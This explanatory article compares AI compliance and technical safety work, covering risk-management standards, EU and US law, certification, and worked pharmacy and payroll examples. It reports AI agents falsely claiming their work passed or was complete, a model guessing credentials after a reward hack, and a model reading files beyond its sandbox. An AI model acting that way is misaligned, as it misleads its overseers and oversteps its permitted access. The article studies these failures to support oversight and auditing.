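# AI Compliance and Technical AI Safety Work Inside Organisations

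## What are AI compliance and technical AI safety work?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence manage its risks through two kinds of work. Compliance work verifies and documents that an organisation meets the laws, standards, contracts and policies that apply to it. Technical safety work uses research and engineering to find out how an AI system can cause harm and to reduce that harm. For example, a lawyer does compliance work by checking that a company's chatbot carries the notices required by law, and an engineer does technical safety work by trying to make the chatbot give dangerous advice and then changing it so that it stops.

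AI compliance and technical AI safety work both borrow their vocabulary from risk management, a field much older than modern AI, though they do not always use its terms in the same sense.

### Basic terms

Most of the definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken measures to reduce it.

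The word "control" comes from a more general standard, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, which defines it as any measure that maintains or modifies a risk. People who work on AI mostly use it for measures that reduce a risk, such as a review step, an access limit or a filter. ISO notes that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect, and much of the argument about AI certificates and audits depends on this point.

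Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, as judged by society's current values. A safe product still has hazards. Because the public tends to take "safe" to mean free of all risk, ISO/IEC advises standards writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", but the AI industry has not adopted this practice.

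### The five stages of risk management

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A hypothetical pharmacy chain illustrates how these stages fit together. The chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about over-the-counter medicines, and it rents the underlying language model from a developer.

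During planning, the chain sets out what the chatbot is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. The users will include worried parents at night and people with poor eyesight or little English. Some will ask about prescription drugs, a use the chain does not intend but can easily foresee. Before testing starts, managers also set a limit of one dangerous answer per 100,000 questions.

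Identification means listing what could go wrong. The main hazard is that the model can state a false dose as fluently as a true one. The event to worry about is the model giving a parent the adult dose for a small child, and the consequence is an overdose.

Analysis means estimating this risk in numbers. Pharmacists grade the chatbot's answers to 10,000 test questions and find 20 dangerous ones, or one in 500. If customers ask 50,000 questions a month, they will receive about 100 dangerous answers. The number of people harmed also depends on whether customers can avoid or limit the harm, which ISO/IEC includes in the probability of harm. If nine in ten customers would check the packet and notice the mistake, about ten a month would miss it.

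Risk evaluation compares the result with the criterion. One in 500 is 200 times the limit, so the chatbot cannot launch as it stands. The name of this stage is confusing because AI developers use "evaluation" for the test itself. An AI researcher would call the pharmacists' 10,000 questions an evaluation, while a risk manager would call them part of the analysis.

Mitigation reduces the risk. The chain adds a filter that catches 99 per cent of dangerous answers and replaces them with the text of the official leaflet. One dangerous answer a month now gets through, or one in 50,000 questions, which is still twice the limit, so the team repeats the process. It finds that half of the remaining dangerous answers concern children and sends all questions about children to a human pharmacist, which lowers the rate to one in 100,000. This is the residual risk, and the figure holds only while the filter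 works as well on real customers' questions as it did on the test questions.

Recording, monitoring and communication happen throughout all five stages. They take up a large part of a compliance officer's week, but Ziosi and colleagues leave them out of their survey to keep it manageable.

### Two definitions of risk

The pharmacy example measured risk as harm to customers, as Guide 51 does. ISO's general standard instead defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad, so risk includes the chance of winning customers from a rival as well as the chance of poisoning a customer.

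The choice of definition changes which problem ranks first. In the European Union, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Suppose the pharmacy's notice is missing from the mobile version of its site. The legal team estimates a 5 per cent chance of a fine each year and a likely amount of €2 million, which gives an expected annual cost of €100,000. Suppose also that a wrong dose puts one customer in hospital each year, and that compensation comes to €40,000. If the chain's objectives are financial, the missing notice is the larger risk. Under Guide 51, the wrong dose ranks first and the notice hardly counts as a risk, because a fine injures nobody and damages no property.

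ISO's wording doesn't require the first ranking. The chain could adopt "no customer comes to harm" as an objective and give it more weight than money, which would reverse the order. But financial objectives are easier to put numbers on, and people who fill in risk registers tend to favour what they can count.

The definitions also differ in what counts as dealing with a risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that "risk treatment" in the general standard includes transferring or accepting a risk. By that definition, the pharmacy could treat its overdose risk by buying liability insurance, even though customers would be just as likely to take the wrong dose. The paper therefore uses only the term "mitigation", meaning measures that make harm less likely or less severe. It takes most of its content from Guide 51, which Ziosi and colleagues think is better suited to frontier AI (the most capable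 general-purpose systems).

The harm-based definition also has a gap. Software that sorts job applications and wrongly rejects qualified people damages neither their health nor their property, so an organisation that adopted ISO/IEC's definition of harm word for word would miss one of the best-known ways AI can wrong people. EU law treats such software as high-risk because, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains, the category covers serious risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

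### Compliance work

Lawyers, privacy and security officers, risk managers and internal auditors do most of this work. They use statutes and regulations, technical standards, contracts with customers and suppliers, and the organisation's own policies to work out what the organisation has to do. They then assign these duties to people and collect proof that those people carried them out.

Compliance work mostly produces documents. A policy sets a rule, for example that no team may release an AI system to customers without a review. A risk register lists the organisation's known risks, usually with an owner, a rating and controls for each. An audit file holds the evidence that the controls operated, such as dated approvals, training records and test reports.

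On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, sent model developers its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, reports that the Office now expects them to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or met its terms in some other way. Almost all of these are documents or decisions that can be dated and signed.

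### Technical safety work

Technical AI safety staff are machine-learning researchers and engineers, along with specialists in particular dangers, such as biologists or professional hackers. They work with the model, its training data, usage logs, incident reports and computing power for experiments. They produce test results, altered models, filters, monitoring tools and research papers, and they advise on whether a model is fit for release.

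Four branches of the work come up constantly:

- Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can help a novice to make a biological weapon.
- Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.
- Interpretability research tries to turn the numbers inside a model into concepts that a person can follow.
- Safeguards are barriers around a model in use, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on access and monitoring for misuse.

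Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 per cent were on making better use of human feedback in training, 24 per cent on interpretability, 13 per cent on robustness (good behaviour on unusual inputs) and 11 per cent on testing for dangerous capabilities. These shares describe a past period and exclude unpublished work, which may be substantial where publication would help an attacker. Delaney and colleagues also observe that no clear line separates safety research from research that makes models more capable. For example, training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more useful, so a company can have commercial reasons to fund it.

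A compliance officer usually knows from the start what the finished file should contain, while a safety researcher often does not know what to test for until someone has come across the first failure.

### The main laws and standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. The framework is organised under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations that follow it should, among other things, set out why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and what matters in the setting where it will run.

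ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and review cycles an organisation uses to run its AI activities. An independent body can audit that system and certify the organisation against the standard. Ziosi and colleagues group it with standards that mainly address narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, and that were largely developed before general-purpose models arrived.

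The EU AI Act, published in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and adds separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, partly because the supporting technical standards were late (European Parliament, *AI Act* timeline, 2025, updated October 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

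A voluntary Code of Practice gives those developers one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The page lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

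California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report meant to guide the officials now implementing the law, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers all three states.

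### Which organisations have both

A few frontier developers employ both compliance and technical safety staff. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework, a developer's own policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, in 2025. Such companies also need people who can connect research to legal duties. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU code, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Preparing such a document requires staff who understand the test results and staff who know which legal obligation each test addresses.

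Like the pharmacy chain, most organisations that use AI have compliance staff but nobody who does safety research. The compliance staff may be only a lawyer and a security officer who took on AI in addition to their other work. Some banks and medical device makers fall in between, with engineers who check a model's performance before it goes into use.

A customer that rents a model can test its answers, limit what it is used for, add a filter and write requirements into the contract. The customer normally cannot retrain the model or look inside it, so it relies on its supplier's safety work. EU law partly addresses this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to document certain information and share it with companies that build on those models. The European Commission has also opened a channel through which these companies can report developers they believe are breaking the rules.

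## How does each kind of work decide that a risk is under control?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands. When it finishes a task, it writes a report, and busy programmers often read the report instead of checking the work. Some of these reports are false. For example, the agent may say that the tests passed when they failed or never ran.

False reports by coding agents are common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 real sessions, in which a language model was used to identify 16,118 episodes where a programmer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58 per cent of those episodes. Objections of all kinds became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that concerned false reports grew.

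Suppose a company that makes payroll software rents a coding agent for its 300 programmers. If a false report lets a faulty change through, thousands of people could receive the wrong pay. Compliance staff and safety researchers would try to prevent this in different ways.

### The compliance route

Compliance work starts from a requirement. The company promises customers in its contracts that it will test every change before release, so a compliance officer adds "coding agent reports tests as passed when they were not" to the risk register and names the head of engineering as the risk's owner.

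The owner then chooses a control, which requires the programmer to attach the test results and a second programmer to approve the change before it goes live. The company's software stores each approval with a name and a date, so the officer has a record that the control operated.

At the end of the quarter, an internal auditor picks 40 of the 2,000 changes at random and finds test results and an approval for every one. If programmers had skipped the step in 7 per cent of changes, a sample of 40 would include at least one of those changes about 19 times in 20, so the auditor can be fairly confident that they skipped it less often than that. The head of engineering signs a statement that the control is working, and the officer marks the risk as under control.

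However, the auditor has estimated how often programmers follow the procedure, not how often the agent's reports are false. If the "test results" are just the agent's own summary, all 40 changes could pass the audit even if some failed their tests, because the second programmer read the same summary. A better control would have the company's own server rerun the tests and attach its log. The register entry, owner and sign-off would look the same with either control.

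### The research route

A researcher starts from a hypothesis, for example that the agent hides failures when the user seems pleased with it. The researcher then designs a test that could disprove the hypothesis.

Anthropic describes a test of this kind in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Researchers gave the model the transcript of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or a missing feature, and asked it to summarise the work. Some requests were neutral and others opened with praise. The model failed if it did not mention the problems unprompted.

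Earlier Claude models failed the test more than half the time, but they didn't necessarily mislead ordinary users that often. Anthropic chose transcripts in which a model had already misled the user, which made the test harder than everyday work. The test was also much shorter than everyday work. Anthropic calls it a "toy" evaluation but expects models that do better on it to do better in real use too.

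Suppose the developer of the payroll company's agent runs 400 such transcripts and the agent hides the failure in 60. The measured rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 19 per cent. If the agent hid the failure in 3 of 20 transcripts, the rate would also be 15 per cent, but the interval would run from 5 to 36 per cent, too wide to show whether a later fix had halved the problem. The interval accounts only for random variation in the sample and can't correct for transcripts that are unlike real work.

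One remedy is to sample real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked the claims in 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24 per cent, which gives an interval of about 33 to 42 per cent. This figure covers false claims of every kind, not only those about tests. The sessions came from programmers who had agreed to make their logs public, so private company work may differ.

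Finding the cause is often the hardest step. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of 48 per cent of the false-report episodes because the logs covered the conversation but not everything that happened in the project. They suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion more than honest reporting, but they did not test this.

A developer can investigate further because it has the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a different fault, in which some training tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then appeared in tasks outside that training. Anthropic audited all the training tasks of that type and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

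Suppose the payroll agent's developer finds a similar cause in training, where the automatic grader gave full marks to any report that claimed success. The developer corrects the grader, retrains the agent and generates 400 new transcripts. The agent now hides the failure in 12 of them, or 3 per cent, with an interval of about 2 to 5 per cent. This interval is far from the earlier one, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

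The developer has to repeat the test for each new model, because a newer model can do worse than an older one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. A later model, Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on the summary test.

Whether a rate of 3 per cent means the risk is under control depends on how many false reports are acceptable. Someone has to decide that, and the researchers who measured the rate may not have the authority to.

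### Evidence of conformity and evidence of safety

The auditor's 40 approvals are evidence of conformity because they show that people followed a requirement. The fall from 15 to 3 per cent means that something harmful now happens less often, which is evidence of safety.

Evidence of conformity can be complete and genuine even when the work is wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a programmer asked an agent to update a proposed change to a shared project. The agent combined the files, passed all 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the proposed change had not been updated. In another case, an agent correctly reported that a service was healthy but wrongly reported that a fix was live, when the service was still running the old version.

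The payroll company's improved control would not have caught the first mistake. Its server would have rerun the 225 tests, they would have passed again, and the auditor would have found a correct log and a valid approval.

Records of conformity count as evidence of safety when someone has separately shown that the control works. If the company knows that rerunning the tests exposes nearly every false claim about them, proof that the server reran them is good evidence that few false claims got through. In the compliance route described above, nobody checked how reliably rerunning the tests exposes false claims.

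The research result is also incomplete, because the 3 per cent figure applies to the agent as its developer tested it. The payroll company may use an older version, connect it to other tools or give it much longer tasks. The developer's test also can't show whether the company's programmers ever look at a log.

### What each route finds and misses

The compliance route covers every system the company uses, including routine ones that researchers would not choose to study. It also assigns responsibility in advance. For example, if employees receive the wrong pay, everyone knows the head of engineering is accountable.

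Compliance staff ask only about the hazards on their list. Yang and colleagues classified agents' false reports without starting from a list. They took 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, compared each one with the logs, and grouped similar errors, which produced eleven types.

The payroll company's register entry is about test results. The closest of the eleven types, misreported results of checks, accounted for only 21 of the 339 claims, or 6.2 per cent. Three other types were much more common:

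- In 110 claims, the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing.
- In 71, it promised that the software would work under a condition that the code didn't handle.
- In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it.

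These proportions may not hold for ordinary reports, since they come from errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Even so, the register entry would have missed most of those errors.

A longer list would help, and several published catalogues of AI risks could supply one. Ziosi and colleagues report that such catalogues can reduce blind spots but may also seem more complete than they are. Even frontier developers rarely commit to looking for unknown risks, according to SaferAI, a non-profit that rates their risk management.

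Researchers sometimes find a hazard while testing for something else. An outside partner evaluating Fable 5.1 had placed it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but let it send code to a program outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used this access to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had not caught it.

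Research covers far fewer systems than compliance work does. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers for 2022 to 2024, and only three were about making AI systems honest. Tang and colleagues used two collections of sessions. In one of them, which Yang and colleagues also used, Anthropic's Claude models produced about 95 per cent of the analysable responses. A company that uses another developer's agent can't assume that the agent fails at the same rate as Claude models. Even for its own models, Anthropic says that its automated audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

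There may also be no one responsible for acting on a research finding. No one at the payroll company, for example, is obliged to act on Yang and colleagues' figure of 37 per cent. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response or correction.

### Three kinds of open problem

How much a checklist can help depends on what people already know, which a paper by Ziosi and colleagues helps to gauge. The paper reviews the literature on each of the five stages of risk management and lists 39 unresolved problems, suggesting who should work on each but proposing no solutions. It classes 12 of them as poor implementation, 18 as conflicts with established risk management and 8 as a lack of scientific consensus, and leaves one unlabelled.

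Poor implementation means people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all. For example, the documentation published with an AI model should describe the model's limitations and how its developer tested it, but studies that the paper cites found that these were among the sections developers most often left blank. A checklist helps because a reviewer can see the blank section and hold up the release until someone fills it in. The checklist can't guarantee that the text is accurate or that anyone will act on it, and Ziosi and colleagues note that documentation does not reduce risk directly.

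The way AI developers set limits on risk can conflict with established practice. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than for how often failures may occur. Anthropic, for instance, judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It uses judgements like these to choose safeguards, but they don't include a probability that anyone will be harmed. A checklist could enforce either kind of limit, but someone would first have to choose between them.

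The third class covers questions that researchers have not yet agreed on. One is how well a new control works when nobody has used it for long. Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector that compares an agent's report with its logs. It flagged 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. Those are good results, but they come from a single set of sessions. Agents will change, and developers might inadvertently train them to make false claims that the detector misses.

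The payroll company could add "detector installed" to its checklist, and an auditor could confirm that programmers had switched the detector on. Adding "detector effective" would achieve little, because experts haven't agreed on what evidence would justify ticking that box. Whoever ticked it would be giving an opinion that later readers would probably mistake for a finding.

The boundaries between the classes are debatable. Ziosi and colleagues treat the question of how to set objectives for AI systems that minimise harm to society as an implementation problem, but their own discussion describes disagreement about whose values the systems should follow. No organisation can resolve that disagreement by carrying out agreed steps more carefully.

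### Where checklists work well

Checklists work best for controls whose strengths and limits people have learned through long use. Much of software testing is like this. Programmers already know to run the tests on a machine the agent can't alter, test the exact version that will go live, and keep the log.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes a case that shows why it matters to test the exact version delivered. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

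The payroll company doesn't need an experiment to establish this. Its more likely problem is that one of its 40 teams will forget the step when busy. A checklist takes a few minutes, and programmers can use it without knowing how language models behave. Outcome studies have produced conflicting results on how much checklists help in practice, but checklists are meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

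Research can also add to the list. Yang and colleagues described work that passed its tests but went to the wrong place, so the company can now require programmers to confirm that each change reached its destination. Results from the same benchmark suggest that a reviewer with little time should first check reports that claim the work is complete. All nine reports identified as unsupported made that claim, while the logs contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion.

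### When one evaluation serves both purposes

The same evaluation can be both an experiment and compliance evidence. Anthropic tests its models for severe risks under a voluntary safety policy and also under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it meets its duties under regimes such as California's law and the EU code. Researchers use the results to understand what a model can do, and compliance staff use them to show that the company assessed the risks as it said it would. Under the framework, Anthropic also brings in outside evaluators, whose findings inform its decisions about whether to launch a model.

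The test of 400 transcripts could serve both purposes too. Researchers would keep the transcripts, the grading rules and the confidence interval. Compliance staff would add the date, the exact version of the agent, the requirement the test addresses and the name of the person who accepted the result. These extra details take little effort to record, and they make someone responsible for the finding.

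The two groups may disagree about when to change a test. Compliance staff have reason to keep it the same, to compare results from year to year. Researchers want to replace it once nearly every model passes, because they no longer learn much from it. Anthropic faced this choice with a test of whether a model admits to being an AI when its instructions give it a human persona. It found that Mythos 5 was truthful in 99 per cent of cases on the original version, then wrote a harder one, with firmer instructions to stay in character and users who hinted at the question instead of asking it outright, for example by requesting a meeting in person. Mythos 5 disclosed that it was an AI in only 58 per cent of cases on the harder version, while a compliance team that had kept the original test would still be recording 99 per cent.

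## What does an AI certificate examine?

Suppose the payroll company asks the coding agent's developer to prove that it manages AI risk well. The developer sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security and a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls. All three are genuine, but none shows how often the agent hides failed tests. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that the developer has a system for managing its AI work and follows it, but the developer decides much of what that system contains.

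### How an organisation gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

An organisation seeking certification first chooses a scope, meaning the parts of the organisation and the AI activities that the management system will cover. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says that a single department of a larger organisation can qualify. The agent's developer might choose "development and supply of the coding agent" as its scope. That would leave out the laboratory that trains its next model and the software its personnel office uses to sort job applications.

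The developer then carries out two assessments. The risk assessment covers how AI could affect the developer's own objectives, for example if a customer cancels after a false report, and uses criteria the developer has set. The impact assessment covers what the agent could do to individuals, groups and society, such as causing an employee to receive the wrong pay. The standard requires organisations to consider the results of the impact assessment when they assess risk, so they can't ignore harm to outsiders entirely, but they still decide how much weight to give it.

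Next, the developer chooses its controls. Annex A of the standard contains 38 of them in nine categories, which 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a help page from a company that sells voice agents, lists as follows:

- policies on AI
- internal organisation
- resources, such as data and tools
- impact assessment
- the life cycle of AI systems
- data
- information for interested parties
- use of AI systems
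- relationships with suppliers and customers

The developer compares the measures it needs with this list and writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls it has adopted, the ones it has left out and its reasons. The developer can also add controls of its own.

One of the life-cycle controls requires an organisation to define how it will check that its AI system works, and by what criteria. The standard does not set a threshold, so the payroll agent's developer might allow the agent to hide a failure in at most 5 per cent of test transcripts, while a rival might allow 20 per cent. Both could satisfy the control if they can justify their figure and show that they applied it.

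The outside certifier begins once the developer has audited itself and its managers have reviewed the results. In stage 1, auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the system. An auditor might pick three releases of the coding agent and ask to see the test report, the limit and the approval for each. If an approval is missing, the auditor records a nonconformity. The developer has to correct any serious nonconformity before it can get the certificate. Someone who was not on the audit team makes the final decision on certification.

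The certificate normally lasts three years. At least once a year, the certifier does a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system. It does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. The certifier can also suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope.

A young company may have few records for auditors to sample. The AIQI Consortium says a new organisation may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, provided it can show that it has suitable procedures, policies and governance. Companies with the same certificate can therefore have very different amounts of operating experience.

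### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditation bodies assess whether a certifier is competent and impartial. BSI, a large British certifier, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by UKAS in the United Kingdom, RvA in the Netherlands and ANAB in the United States, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a customer should check which accreditation body, if any, the certificate names.

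All accredited certifiers of management systems work to a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) added ISO/IEC 42006 for those that certify AI management systems. It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the use of outside experts, remote audits and sampling when a client has several sites. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the specific competence criteria to how new the market is. An auditor who has spent a career on factory quality systems may not know what to ask about training data.

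About 14 of the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006 deal with calculating audit time. This matters because certifiers compete for clients. A certifier that offers a two-day audit will be cheaper than one that requires ten days, but its auditors will see far fewer records.

### Certifying a management system and certifying a product

Electric kettles show the difference between the two kinds of certification. To certify a kettle, a laboratory boils water in it, measures how much current leaks into the casing and compares the result with a fixed limit. The certificate names the model of kettle. An auditor can certify the factory's quality management system without testing a kettle, by checking that the factory has procedures for design, inspection and complaints and that its workers follow them.

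ISO/IEC 42001 certification is like the factory audit. The coding agent's developer could have held a valid certificate both when the agent hid failures in 15 per cent of test transcripts and after retraining cut the rate to 3 per cent. At 15 per cent, an auditor would have looked for evidence that the developer had recorded the result, compared it with its own limit and started to correct the problem. That is how a management system is supposed to work, and a developer that finds and fixes such problems is better than one that never looks. But a customer who used the agent before the retraining would still have received the false reports.

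There is still a good argument for certifying the organisation. AI developers release new models every few months, so a certificate for one version would soon describe a model customers no longer use. A sound management system carries over to the next version. Product certification also needs agreed tests, and the AIQI Consortium says that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when its developer retrains it.

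The breadth of ISO/IEC 42001 also has a drawback. *What about ISO 42001*, a page from the rival certifier HITRUST, points out that the standard has organisations consider matters as varied as climate change and their competitors, but intentionally does not cover AI cybersecurity very deeply. The point is fair, though HITRUST has a commercial reason to stress it.

### SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1

A SOC 2 report also mainly covers an organisation's controls, although it is tied to particular services. The accounting firm that writes it applies criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period. It describes the auditor's tests and results, so customers learn more from it than from a one-page certificate.

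The institute's five categories of criteria are security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest Type 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers every category except processing integrity. The four covered categories matter a great deal to a customer who sends confidential files to a chatbot, but they have little to do with whether the chatbot's answers are true or whether it would help someone build a weapon.

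AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is closer to a product test. According to Schellman, a firm that audits against the standard, AIUC first helps the client close gaps in its policies and technical measures. It then tests the agent in production with adversarial scenarios to look for problems such as invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in text the agent reads. Finally, an independent auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the client conforms. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also describes a combination of adversarial testing and structured audit.

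For the payroll company, this certificate would be the most relevant so far, because someone other than the developer would have tried to make the agent fail. The company would still need to ask which agent and which version AIUC tested, and whether any scenario involved a false report about the agent's own work. The arrangement is also less independent than accredited ISO certification, because AIUC wrote the standard, helps clients meet it, runs the tests and accredits the auditors.

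### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates individual AI systems, so its assessments are closer to product certification than those under ISO/IEC 42001. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications but not normally coding agents.

Article 9 requires a company that sells such software to manage the software's risks throughout its life. The company must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the software against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. For example, it might set a limit on the difference between the rates at which the software rejects qualified men and qualified women.

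Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system. It must include written procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping, incident reporting and monitoring after sale, and set out clearly who is responsible for what. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires providers to scale this system to the size of their organisation. Small companies can therefore keep simpler procedures but must provide the same level of protection.

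For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, the company itself must assess whether its product meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for these uses, with no outside assessor (Springlex, 2024). The company checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, declares conformity "on its sole responsibility" (Annex VI, quoted in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*), and puts the CE mark on the product. A CE mark on hiring software therefore represents the seller's own declaration, although the authorities can later investigate the product and fine the seller.

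Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, follow a different rule. They may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the official European standards for the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can go further than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally would. It has a right to see the training and test data, it can demand more tests, and it must carry out suitable tests itself if the provider's are inadequate.

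AI inside a product covered by its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment that law requires, with the AI requirements added. Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed official standards. The amended Act keeps that option only for manufacturers that have also followed standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

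Being powerful does not by itself make the largest language models high-risk systems. Their developers can follow the Code of Practice instead, but the European Union notes that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity.

### What the European standards cover so far

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. The main legal benefit of following one is the presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that anyone who complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that those requirements have not been met.

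An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this benefit. The Commission says that the standard's goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a new standard, EN 18286. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the October 2025 draft (prEN 18286) as turning Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

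EN 18286 covers quality management, which is one of ten areas for which the Commission requested standards. The other nine include risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything" is too strong. The seller of recruitment software can now rely on EN 18286 to show that it has the right procedures, but it needs other evidence to show that the software is accurate enough.

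A separate standard, prEN 18228, covers risk management. It was still a draft in autumn 2026, when the German standards body DIN held a public enquiry on it from 11 September to 11 November. According to DIN's summary, *AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It also excludes risks to organisations, such as fines. In the pharmacy example, the standard would cover the wrong dose but not the cost of the missing chatbot notice.

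Until standards cover all the technical requirements, biometric providers cannot use them to avoid outside assessment. The postponed high-risk duties start to apply to these providers on 2 December 2027. The European Union's reasons for the delay included the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

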